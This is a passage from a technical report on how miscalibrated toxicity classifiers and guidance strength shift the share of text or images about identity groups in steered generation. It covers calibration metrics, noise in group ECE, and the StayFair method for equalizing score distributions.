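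The problem extends beyond these two sets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. The choice of raters also matters. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a general pool of raters found 7.2% of comments toxic, while a pool of African American raters found 4.5% toxic. But the general pool was less likely to call a comment a threat.

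Calibration measures cannot detect this kind of error without better labels. If a classifier exactly reproduced the judgments of raters who misread AAE, its calibration error on their labels would be zero. By the standard of the African American raters in that study, scores calibrated to the general pool would be 2.7 percentage points, or 60%, too high on average.

### Why training can enlarge the error

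Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied when image classifiers amplify the imbalance in their training data rather than just copy it. They divided photographs into two classes and inverted the colors of some, making inverted and normal images two artificial groups. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the images in the positive class and 80% in the negative class. A classifier could then guess the class fairly well just from whether an image was inverted.

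Early in training, the classifiers became accurate on images whose class matched the majority pattern for their group, but did badly on the exceptions. The resulting bias amplification shrank as they learned to recognize the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making the object the group and whether an image was inverted the class, early training weakened the bias instead.

A further experiment varied the difficulty directly by blending two photographs into each image, one showing the class and the other showing the group. When the group photograph was faint, the classifiers' predictions were less biased than the labels. Once it was more visible than the class photograph, the bias in the predictions began to rise and eventually exceeded the bias in the labels.

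Group signals can also be easier for toxicity classifiers to detect than toxicity. An identity word is a single token, and a dialect shows in spelling and vocabulary, but recognizing an insult can require understanding the whole sentence. It's therefore plausible that these classifiers also rely on group signals more than the data justifies, especially if they are small or undertrained. Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups, and list language among the areas that need further study.

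They also found only a weak relationship between amplification and calibration error. In larger networks the two rose together, but in smaller ones amplification fell as calibration error rose. Low calibration error therefore does not rule out amplification.

### Expected calibration error, with and without a sign

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts texts into bins by score, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and averages the bins' errors, weighted by the number of texts in each:

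ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |s̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, n is the total number of texts, s̄_b is the average toxicity score in the bin, and ȳ_b is the share of its texts that are toxic. Suppose 900 comments score 0.05 and 6% of them are toxic, while another 100 score 0.70 and 50% of them are toxic. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) uses this form. Other papers, such as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), replace the score with the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the answer it favors. The choice affects what "overconfident" means. *V-ECE* (2026) calls a classifier overconfident when its favored answer is right less often than predicted. If a classifier gives some comments a toxicity score of 0.2 and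 30% of them are toxic, it is overconfident, because it gives them an 80% chance of being harmless and only 70% are. But its toxicity score is too low. An overconfident classifier can therefore make a group look either more or less toxic than it is.

The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, which determines whether steering makes a generator write less or more about a group. An ECE of 0.10 is compatible with either. The obvious fix is to leave out the absolute value:

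signed error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (s̄_b − ȳ_b)

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this signed error, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its weakness is that errors in different bins can cancel. The sum equals the average score minus the overall share of toxic texts, however the scores are binned. Suppose half of a group's comments score 0.2 and 10% of them are toxic, while the other half score 0.8 and 90% of them are toxic. The signed error is zero, but the ECE is 0.10. Steering away from toxicity would then produce too few of the mostly harmless comments and too many of the mostly toxic ones.

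*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that the signed and unsigned measures are usually almost the same size, because most models err in one direction for nearly all predictions. That result is for whole models, not identity groups. (The paper also uses the opposite sign, so a negative value means overconfidence.) It is safer to add up the overestimates and the underestimates separately, so that they can't cancel out. The two totals sum to the ECE.

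### One classifier and eight identity groups

Surana's experiment on Civil Comments is one of the more detailed tests of calibration by group. Surana used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the classifier and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. Surana defines a group's calibration gap as its expected calibration error (ECE) minus the ECE of comments that mention no identity. The classifier with the overall ECE of 0.013 was trained in the ordinary way, by minimizing the average error over all comments.

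Surana also tried two training methods designed to treat groups more equally. Reweighting gives more influence to comments with a rare combination of identity and label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps shifting weight during training toward whichever group has the highest error.

| Comments that mention | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, reweighting | Gap, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
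| Jewish people | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| gay people | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
| Black people | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| white people | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Muslims | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| men | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| Christians | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
| women | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |

Reweighting widened every gap, even though it improved the ranking of comments. A toxic comment from the rest of the data outscored a harmless comment about white people 78% of the time with ordinary training and 88% of the time with reweighting. The reweighted classifier might therefore suit a developer who only reranks finished drafts, but probably not one who multiplies probabilities by the classifier's scores.

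Reweighting lowered the average toxicity score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but it raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. The score of one of these comments, "His skin is white like the Clintons," rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

Group DRO nearly closed the gaps, but only by making calibration poor for all groups. The ECE for comments that mention no identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Surana also reports an overall ECE of 0.134, which is inconsistent with the group figures because an overall ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs, which is about 0.12. With either overall figure, the classifier's calibration error was about ten times as large as before.

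None of the corrections Surana applied after training solved the problem. Temperature scaling uses one setting for every text to move all scores closer to 0.5 or further from it. For all three classifiers, the best setting left the scores unchanged. A single setting can't fix errors that differ between groups, nor can it lower all the scores if they are too high on both sides of 0.5.

Choosing a separate cut-off for each group hardly helped. The gap in error rate between comments that mention white people and comments that mention no identity went from 19.9 percentage points to 19.7, and the gap for comments that mention Muslims rose from 9.3 to 11.2. Setting aside the 30% of comments the ordinary classifier was least certain about reduced its overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points, because the classifier gave confident scores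 to many of the comments it got wrong.

Surana concludes that the ordinary classifier is "systematically overconfident on identity-mentioning content". The gaps alone can't establish this, because they have no sign and so don't show whether the scores are too high or too low. The mistakes Surana prints are all harmless comments with high toxicity scores, which suggests the scores are too high, but Surana picked them to illustrate that failure.

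The classifier also did poorly on text from another source. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, it scored a hateful post above a harmless one only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The equivalent figure for toxic and harmless comments in Civil Comments was 94%. A developer who steers with such a classifier can't assume its accuracy or calibration will carry over to generated text.

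### How much of the gap is noise

Because ECE counts random scatter as error, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite sample. Suppose it scores 83 comments 0.2, and each of them has exactly a 20% chance of being toxic. On average 16.6 will be toxic, but in any one sample there will probably be a few more or a few less. With a single bin and a true rate p, the average result is about

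√(2/π) × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a classifier with no bias, the measured error would be 0.035 on 83 comments and 0.002 on 18,217 comments, the number in Surana's test that mention no identity. Comparing the two samples would therefore show a gap of 0.033 even though the classifier is unbiased.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows how small samples inflate measured calibration error, using a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. For the same model, a measure closely related to ECE averaged 0.0130 on samples of 500 patients but only 0.0044 on samples of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 on the small samples.

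A difference in sample size can easily be mistaken for unfairness. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared test images of light-skinned patients with a smaller random sample of the same images. Most of the calibration measures differed significantly between the two sets, even though both came from the same group.

With more bins, each bin contains fewer comments and the noise grows. For a calibrated classifier, the expected ECE becomes roughly

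0.8 / √n × Σ_b √(n_b / n × ȳ_b × (1 − ȳ_b))

The expected ECE from noise depends on how a group's scores are spread over Surana's 15 bins, but two cases give a rough range. Suppose 80% of the group's comments fall in the lowest bin, where 3% are toxic, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 bins. Then about 13% of the group's comments are toxic, close to the figure for comments about women in Civil Comments, and the expected ECE is 0.67 / √n. If only 50% fall in the lowest bin, 28% are toxic, as in comments about gay people, and the expected ECE is 0.96 / √n.

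| Comments that mention | Number | Reported ECE | ECE expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.073–0.106 |
| gay people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.059–0.085 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.055–0.080 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.043–0.061 |
| white people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.040–0.058 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 0.031–0.044 |
| men | 506 | 0.043 | 0.030–0.043 |
| women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.028–0.040 |

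The smallest groups have the highest ECEs, and noise alone would produce nearly the same order across the table. Even the groups with more than 500 comments are too small to rule out noise. The reported ECE for comments about women is four times the ECE for comments that mention no identity, but noise alone could make it nearly six times as high, because there are 32 times as many comments that mention no identity.

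Comments about white people are the clearest exception. Their ECE is 0.029 above the top of the noise range, which is about two and a half times its typical chance variation. The excess for comments about Jewish people is larger, 0.038, but chance could more easily explain it because there are 83 comments. For comments about gay people, whose toxic share matches the second case, noise could explain 0.085 of the reported ECE of 0.096.

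Noise adds less to the reported ECE when the true error is large, so subtracting the noise would not give the true error. For comments about white people, the true error could be from about 0.03 to nearly the reported 0.087. For women, it could be close to zero or close to 0.04. Some real miscalibration is likely, since the reported ECE for most of the groups exceeds even the upper estimate of the noise. But the groups overlap, so these aren't eight independent results.

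Surana reports confidence intervals, and for ordinary training none of the eight includes zero. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test comments and recalculating the gap. Resampling adds to the noise already in the data, which shifts the results upward. For comments about gay people, the estimated gap is 0.087, but the interval runs from 0.075 to 0.166. For a small group, such an interval could exclude zero even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

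The damage from reweighting is much harder to attribute to noise. Reweighting raised the ECE to about 0.26 for both comments about white people and comments about Black people, at least three times what noise would be expected to produce.

Anyone with the classifier's scores could settle the question more precisely with a version of consistency resampling, as Lane (2025) calls it in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. This method replaces the real labels with random ones drawn according to the scores, so that a comment with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being labelled toxic. Repeating this many times and calculating each group's ECE each time shows the range of values to expect if the classifier were calibrated. A reported ECE well above that range is evidence of real miscalibration.

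## How score errors change what the generator writes

A wrong score changes how often the generator writes one text compared with another. We can add up these changes over all the texts in a group to find how much steering raises or lowers the group's share of the output. This calculation shows why a classifier that looks accurate overall can still remove most of a small group from the output.

### From scores to group shares

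Steering at strength w gives each text a probability proportional to P(x) × s(x)^w. Adding up these products over every text in a group A gives

P(A) × E_A[s^w]

P(A) is A's share of the unsteered output. E_A[s^w] is the average of s(x)^w over the texts in A, counting each text as often as the unsteered generator writes it. A second group B has a total of the same form. Dividing one total by the other removes the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to 1:

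P_w(A) / P_w(B) = P(A) / P(B) × E_A[s^w] / E_B[s^w]

Steering therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of their average scores. Kim and colleagues derive this formula for image generators, but it holds for any generator that a developer steers by multiplying probabilities by scores.

The formula is exact if the program reweights finished drafts. If the program steers one token at a time, the formula is exact when w = 1 and the scores are consistent, and approximate otherwise. Kim and colleagues prove a similar limitation for image generators, whose actual output follows the formula only in an idealized mathematical setting. The averages also have to come from the generator's own text, not from a collection of online comments.

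With a pass-or-fail filter, the averages become the groups' pass rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters of the kind developers use to clean training data on samples of web text, each with about 128,000 mentions of known people. One toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 0.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The odds of women against men fell by only 0.6% despite this threefold difference, because the pass rates were 99.1% and 99.7%. A filter for text quality had a much larger effect in the other direction. It removed 33.1% of the sentences for Western women and 44.6% for Western men, which raised the odds of women against men by 21%.

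At w = 1, the formula uses the groups' ordinary average scores. Suppose each average is right, meaning that it equals the fraction of the group's texts that are non-toxic. The odds after steering are then

P(A) × P(a | A) / [P(B) × P(a | B)]

By Bayes' theorem, these are the true odds of A against B among non-toxic texts. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this result to any weights that turn one distribution into another. The odds are still correct when individual scores are wrong, provided the errors average out within each group. They are also correct if every group's average is off by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

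In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) call predictions multiaccurate if they are right on average in every group an auditor can identify. This condition is weaker than multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right at every score within every group. The definition allows a small error averaged over the whole population, so the error within a small group can be large. A tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of up to 0.10 in a group that makes up 10% of texts, and up to 0.50 in a group that makes up 2%.

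### Errors that cancel in the overall average

A classifier can have the right average score over all texts and the wrong average in every group. Suppose group A makes up 10% of a generator's text and group B the other 90%, and 90% of the texts in each group are non-toxic. A classifier gives every text in A a score of 0.72 for "not toxic" and every text in B a score of 0.92. The overall average is exactly right:

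0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.90

The large error in the small group cancels the small error in the large group. But steering depends on the ratio of 0.72 to 0.92, which is 0.78, and an exponent above 1 makes that ratio smaller.

| Guidance strength | A's odds multiplied by | A's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9% |

If the classifier had given every text the correct average of 0.90, A's share would have stayed at 10% at every strength.

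An overall calibration check would give some warning here, because 90% of the texts that score 0.72 are non-toxic and the ECE is 0.036. But a slightly different classifier would pass the check perfectly. Suppose it still scores all of A at 0.72, but also gives that score to one sixth of B, and only 60% of the texts in that sixth are non-toxic. It scores the rest of B at 0.96, and 96% of those texts are non-toxic.

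Two fifths of the texts that score 0.72 now belong to A and three fifths to B, and exactly 72% of these texts are non-toxic. The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero. But the average scores remain 0.72 for A and 0.92 for B, so A's share still falls to 8.0% at w = 1. It falls to 2.9% at w = 5 and 0.7% at w = 10. These two shares are slightly lower than before because B's scores now vary, which affects the result at strengths above 1.

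Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the overall ECE. If 1% of texts mention a group and a classifier scores them 0.45 instead of the correct 0.90, this adds only 0.0045 to the overall ECE. At w = 1, the same error halves the group's share of the generated text.

ECE can also mislead because it measures differences, while steering depends on ratios. Lowering a group's average score from 0.90 to 0.72 reduces its odds by 20%. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.12 is an error of the same size but reduces the odds by 60%. The same calibration error can therefore do much more damage when few texts have the desired attribute than when most do.

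### Separating the classifier's error from other causes

A group's low share in steered text isn't always the classifier's fault. The generator may have written too little about the group to begin with, or its texts about the group may really be more toxic. At w = 1, the formula separates these causes:

steered odds = unsteered odds × (true rate in A / true rate in B) × (error factor of A / error factor of B)

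The true rate is the fraction of a group's texts that are non-toxic. The error factor is the group's average score divided by its true rate, so it equals 1 when the two match.

Suppose a developer wants 12% of the output to be about group A, but the unsteered generator writes only 10%. Of its texts about A, 80% are non-toxic, compared with 90% of the rest. Steering with a perfect classifier would therefore reduce A's share to 9.0%. The actual classifier gives texts about A an average score of 0.64 instead of 0.80, but its average for the rest is correct, so A's share falls to 7.3%. The total shortfall is 4.7 percentage points, of which 2.0 come from the generator, 1.0 from the true difference in toxicity, and 1.7 from the classifier's error.

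A better classifier can recover only the last part. The "guidance bias" that Kim and colleagues measure in image generators combines the last two, so a large value doesn't by itself mean the classifier is wrong. A true difference isn't necessarily acceptable. It may exist because the generator learned to write abuse about the group, and steering then removes the abuse without replacing it. If human raters misread a dialect as offensive, part of the classifier's error will look like a true difference.

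To tell a true difference from a classifier error, an auditor can compare texts that have the same score. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines miscalibration within groups at a score z as

δ(z) = E[Y | score z, group 1] − E[Y | score z, group 0]

For a steering classifier, Y = 1 if a text is non-toxic. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, δ is zero at every score, even if one group has far more toxic texts, because toxic texts get lower scores. In the example of the classifier with an overall ECE of zero, 90% of group A's texts that score 0.72 are non-toxic, but only 60% of group B's are. The overall ECE does not show this gap of 30 percentage points.

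The comparison works only at scores that both groups receive. It also misses errors that affect both groups in the same way. If a classifier returned the square of every correct score, δ would still be zero, but the groups' shares could change.

Another way to isolate the classifier's contribution is to change the classifier and keep the generator. Kim and colleagues did this with handwritten digits colored red or green. In the training images, the share of red rose in equal steps from 20% for the first digit to 80% for the last. They trained one classifier on these images and another on images with the proportions reversed. When they steered the same generator with each classifier and raised the steering strength, the color shares moved in opposite directions. Since the generator was the same, the reversal must have come from the classifiers.

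### What the generator says about a group

The odds formula works for any two sets of texts, so it can also compare neutral and hostile texts about a group. A group can appear in the right share of texts even when too many of those texts are hostile.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that giving every member of a group the group's true average score is calibrated but hurts the members who deserve a higher score. Suppose 90% of a generator's texts about gay people are harmless and a classifier scores them all 0.90. At w = 1, texts about gay people make up the right share of the output, but the generator writes the harmless ones too rarely and the hostile ones too often.

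In the next example, group A again makes up 10% of the text, and 10% of the texts in each group are toxic. The classifier gives harmless texts in group B a score of 0.95 and toxic ones 0.45. The table shows the output at w = 5 for different scores in group A.

| Scores in A (neutral, hostile) | Neutral texts about A, share of output | Hostile texts about A, share of output | Hostile share of texts about A |
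|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| same as in B (0.95, 0.45) | 10.0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| both too low (0.75, 0.25) | 3.3% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| no distinction (0.90, 0.90) | 7.7% | 0.9% | 10% |
| hostile too high (0.95, 0.85) | 9.9% | 0.6% | 6% |
| neutral too low, hostile too high (0.75, 0.85) | 3.3% | 0.7% | 17% |

Borkan and colleagues distinguish the same basic errors in toxicity classifiers, where a group's scores can be too high, too low, or too similar for toxic and harmless texts. When the "not toxic" scores are too low for all texts about group A, steering removes neutral statements along with hostile ones. The few texts about A that remain are almost all polite, so a developer who measured only toxicity would judge the steering successful.

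In the last row, steering away from toxicity makes the texts about A more hostile on average than without steering. This can't happen if the scores are calibrated within the group, because non-toxic texts then score at least as high on average as the group as a whole. Gopalan and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for weights in general. They also show that correct group averages are not enough, because the texts that deserve the most weight can still get far too little.

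A classifier that relies on identity words can make both errors. *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* (Madhavan and Wadhawan, 2023) uses a simple model to show how a neutral text gets a high toxicity score. Each word's score is the fraction of training sentences containing it that are toxic, and a sentence gets the score of its most toxic word. A sentence containing "gay" therefore can't score below the word itself, however friendly the rest is.

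They also compared seven classifiers trained by standard methods. The toxicity scores for "gay" ranged from 0.37 to 1.00, and those for "female" from 0.00 to 0.44. Three small neural networks scored "gay" at 0.99 or more and "female" at almost zero. If whole sentences about gay people scored as high as the word "gay" did in these networks, steering would remove nearly all of them even at w = 1.

Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest replacing the word with likely alternatives and counting only the average change in the score. This reduced the scores for "gay" to between 0.11 and 0.22. The comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show how much of the group's share in generated text the change would restore.

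Classifiers miss hostile text when it avoids the words they have learned to detect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI with more than five million queries. On HateXplain, a set of short and often explicit posts, the services flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless posts as hateful. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hatred is mostly implicit, they missed 33% to 75% of the hateful texts.

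Google's service hardly distinguished hateful texts about Jewish people from harmless ones. It flagged 385 of the 400 in ToxiGen, although half of the 400 were harmless. Jigsaw's Perspective made the opposite error across the whole collection, missing 75.4% of the hateful texts while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

These rates depend on the cut-off for calling a text hateful, but a steering formula may use the scores directly. Perspective gave a hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a harmless one 83% of the time, so many of the hateful texts it missed must have scored higher than most harmless texts. A formula that uses the scores directly would still have made those texts less likely, so the miss rate overstates how much hostile text would get past it.

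The researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 errors to find their causes. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences with an identity word. Of the hateful texts the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target group indirectly. Words with positive associations, such as "lucky" and "brave", also helped hateful texts go undetected. A generator steered by such a classifier could therefore avoid neutral statements about a group but still write insults that don't name it.

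In another test, the researchers replaced only the words for minorities in each sentence with words for the corresponding majority. The swaps changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. The researchers attribute this to hateful sentences already scoring close to the maximum, so an identity word can't raise the score much.

But steering multiplies by the "not toxic" score, and on that scale the effect can be reversed. Suppose an identity word raises the toxicity score of a harmless sentence from 0.05 to 0.13 and that of a hateful sentence from 0.95 to 0.98. The "not toxic" score then falls by 8% for the harmless sentence and by 60% for the hateful one, so the identity word makes the remaining texts about the group less hostile. However, at w = 5 the harmless sentence's odds relative to the same sentence about the majority still fall by more than a third.

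Words for LGBTQ people raised the toxicity scores in every service and both sentence collections, while words for Latino people usually led to lower scores than "white" in the same sentence. Steering with such a classifier would tend to reduce text about LGBTQ people and favor text about Latino people, including some that is hostile.

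## Why stronger steering shifts group shares even when scores are calibrated

A group can lose most of its share of the output even if the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated within every group. Suppose a generator writes equally often about two groups, A and B, and half of the texts in each group have the attribute the developer wants. The classifier gives every text in A a score of 0.5. In B, it gives half of the texts a score of 0.1, and 10% of those have the attribute. It gives the other half a score of 0.9, and 90% of those have the attribute. The scores are calibrated in both groups and average 0.5 in each.

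Steering multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the groups' averages of s^w, so A's share depends on the strength.

| Guidance strength | Average of s^w in A | Average of s^w in B | A's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 37.9% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.295 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.6% |

At w = 1, only a group's average score matters. Larger exponents favor a group whose scores vary. For example, the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.50, but the squares of 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 0.82. As w rises further, the result depends increasingly on the highest scores, which puts A at a disadvantage because none of its texts scores above 0.5.

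The classifier is less informative about A because it can't separate texts with the attribute from texts without it. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) warns of the same problem in scores that rate people's risk. A group's high-risk and low-risk members can all receive the same intermediate score under a condition almost equivalent to calibration within groups. Google's moderation service hardly distinguished hateful from harmless texts about Jewish people, so calibrating its scores for those texts would bunch the scores around the group's average.

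Stronger steering raises the fraction of generated texts with the attribute from 66% at w = 1 to 86% at w = 5. But 16 of those 20 percentage points come from writing less about A. If A had kept its half of the output, the fraction at w = 5 would have been 70%.

The effect reverses below w = 1, and A's share is 52.8% at w = 0.5. Filters can also raise or lower A's share. A threshold of 0.7 removes all of A, while one of 0.4 keeps all of A and half of B, which gives A two thirds of the output. Keeping the best of ten drafts leaves A with 5.6% of the output.

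Economists have studied this effect in hiring and admissions. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a selective school that estimates each applicant's skill from evidence such as grades and letters. Skill has the same normal distribution in two groups, but the evidence is noisier for one of them, for instance because the school doesn't know the letter writers. The school corrects for any bias in the evidence and makes the best estimates it can. Its estimates for the group with noisier evidence still cluster closer to the mean, so fewer of them clear a high bar. Garg and colleagues prove that this group always gets less than its share of places if the school admits fewer than half of its applicants.

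For example, suppose the groups are equally large, and the estimates capture 75% of the variance in skill in one group and 50% in the other. A school that admits the top 10% would give the second group 39% of its places, and one that admits the top 1% would give it 21%. Raising w has much the same effect as admitting a smaller fraction of applicants.

### A condition that keeps group shares fixed

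Group shares would stay the same at every steering strength if the scores had the same distribution in every group. The same fraction of each group's texts would score above 0.9, the same fraction between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls this strong demographic parity. Ordinary demographic parity requires only that the same fraction of each group pass one threshold, so the fractions can still differ at other thresholds. Some methods equalize only the average scores, which would not prevent the shift in the example above because the averages there were already equal.

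Kim and colleagues extend strong demographic parity to guidance and prove that it is enough. If the scores have the same distribution in A and B, then so do their powers, and for every w ≥ 0

E_A[s^w] = E_B[s^w]

P_w(A) / P_w(B) = P(A) / P(B) × E_A[s^w] / E_B[s^w] = P(A) / P(B)

The same argument applies to any rule that weights a text by its score alone, including a filter or a reranker. For scores between 0 and 1, the condition is also necessary for group shares to stay fixed at every strength, because the averages of s, s², s³ and so on determine the score distribution. A weaker condition can keep a group's share fixed only at some strengths.

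The theorem concerns the target distribution, P(x) × s(x)^w, but a program that steers one token at a time may not reach it. Suppose half of the finished texts in each group score 0.9 and half score 0.1, so strong demographic parity holds for finished texts. The first word determines whether a text is about A or B. In B, it also determines whether the text will score 0.9 or 0.1, but in A the score stays at 0.5 until the last word.

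Reweighting finished drafts would leave A's share at 50%. Steering every token at w = 5 would lower it to 9.6%, because the program would choose the first word using the same scores as in the opening example. The definition Kim and colleagues use therefore requires equal distributions at every stage of an image's generation. For text, the counterpart would be equal distributions at every length of unfinished text.

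### Model bias and guidance bias

Strong demographic parity keeps a group's share fixed even if that share is wrong. If a generator writes about A in 5% of its texts and the target is 10%, the share stays at 5%. Kim and colleagues divide bias into two parts, guidance bias and model bias. Strong demographic parity prevents guidance bias, which is the change in share caused by changing the strength, but not model bias, which is already present at the reference strength. The reference is usually the strength at which the generator runs without extra guidance, or the one at which it was debiased. If the target in the opening example is 50%, the model bias is zero and the guidance bias at w = 5 is −40.4 percentage points.

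The two parts can also have opposite signs. Kim and colleagues found that, for some occupations, stronger guidance moved the share of women in generated images closer to one half. In those cases, removing the guidance bias would increase the total bias.

### Retraining the classifier on face photographs

To test the condition, Kim and colleagues steered an image generator toward smiling faces and, separately, toward blond hair. They generated 256 images at each of eight guidance strengths from 0 to 13, and repeated this with six random seeds. Another classifier labeled the gender of each face. They measured guidance bias as the highest share of women at any strength minus the lowest.

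Their method, StayFair, adds a penalty for unequal score distributions when training the steering classifier:

loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the groups' scores

The distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two samples of the same size, it is the average absolute difference between scores paired in sorted order. In the opening example, the pairs are 0.5 with 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.9, so the distance is 0.4 even though the averages are equal. Jiang and colleagues prove that this distance also equals the absolute difference between the groups' pass rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

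Kim and colleagues set λ to 3. StayFair pairs images with similar noise levels because the classifier has to score images at every stage from pure noise to finished picture, and its scores naturally depend on the amount of noise.

| Training method | Range for smiling (points) | Range for blond hair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6 | 39.2 |
| Reweighting | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| Group DRO | 11.9 | 29.2 |
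| StayFair | 3.5 | 12.4 |

Neither reweighting nor Group DRO, which Surana also tried on toxicity scores, directly matches the score distributions. StayFair reduced the range much further, and its images scored better on two quality measures than those from ordinary guidance. With 256 images, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about 3 points, so the remaining range for smiling may be mostly noise.

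Only part of the 39.2 points for blond hair comes from classifier error. At strength 0, the generator produces faces of every kind, but most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so steering toward blond hair would raise the share of women even with perfect scores. StayFair therefore suppresses some of a true difference along with the error.

StayFair's penalty also differs slightly from the theorem's condition. It compares blond women's scores with blond men's, and other women's scores with other men's. If blond hair is more common among women, both comparisons can match while women still score higher overall. StayFair resamples the photographs to balance its training batches, but this doesn't change how many blond women and men the generator produces. That may be one reason a 12.4-point range remained.

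### Guidance without a separate classifier

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain, so Kim and colleagues adjust the empty prompt, which the generator uses for its prediction without the attribute. They shift the prompt's numerical representation toward "male" or "female" until the share of women changes as little as possible with guidance strength.

In tests on prompts for 33 occupations, StayFair reduced the average range from 15.9 to 8.4 points with FLUX.2, a recent image generator. But at the worst strength, the share of women was still 36.0 points away from an even split, compared with 44.3 before. Most of that bias came from the model, which StayFair does not change.

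Debiasing the generator didn't remove the guidance bias either. After Kim and colleagues applied an existing debiasing method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 at one guidance strength, the range across strengths was 13.2 points. Using a separately debiased version for each strength raised the range to 30.6, because each version had a different remaining bias. Adding StayFair to the version debiased at one strength lowered it to 7.6.

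The empty prompt also helps explain why guidance favored men. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share of images in 96.2% of the tests for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones. Images from the empty prompt leaned female, and guidance pushes away from the empty prompt, so it pushed toward men. Shifting the empty prompt toward "male" reduced the difference.

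In the experiment with red and green digits, where swapping the classifier reversed the drift in colors, the color shares were within about 2 points of the training data under classifier-free guidance at w = 1. They moved further away as the strength increased, and about two thirds of that movement came between the two lowest strengths. Even modest guidance can therefore cause most of the bias.

A perfect classifier would recognize a finished digit from its shape and leave the color shares unchanged. But in an image that is still mostly noise, color is probably easier to detect than shape. If so, the color shares drift for the same reason as in the example where the first word of a text revealed more about B than about A.

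### Other sampling settings

Settings other than guidance strength also change group shares. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained image generators fixed and varied only how they produced images. Stereotyped combinations, such as young women and old men, could be less common than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, but became more common with strong guidance.

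In Stable Diffusion portraits of lawyers, the majority gender's share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of sampling steps, so the other gender's share varied about fourfold, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Beyond a fairly low number of steps, image quality stopped improving but the bias kept growing. Roos and colleagues suspect that with few steps, numerical errors early in the process lead the generator to rarer kinds of images, but they haven't shown this directly. Whatever the cause, a measurement of guidance bias is valid only for the other sampling settings used at the time.

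All of these experiments used images. Apparently no one has published a test of whether equal score distributions keep group shares steady in generated text. The theorem applies to text too, but the penalty might affect a text classifier differently, and texts can belong to many overlapping groups.

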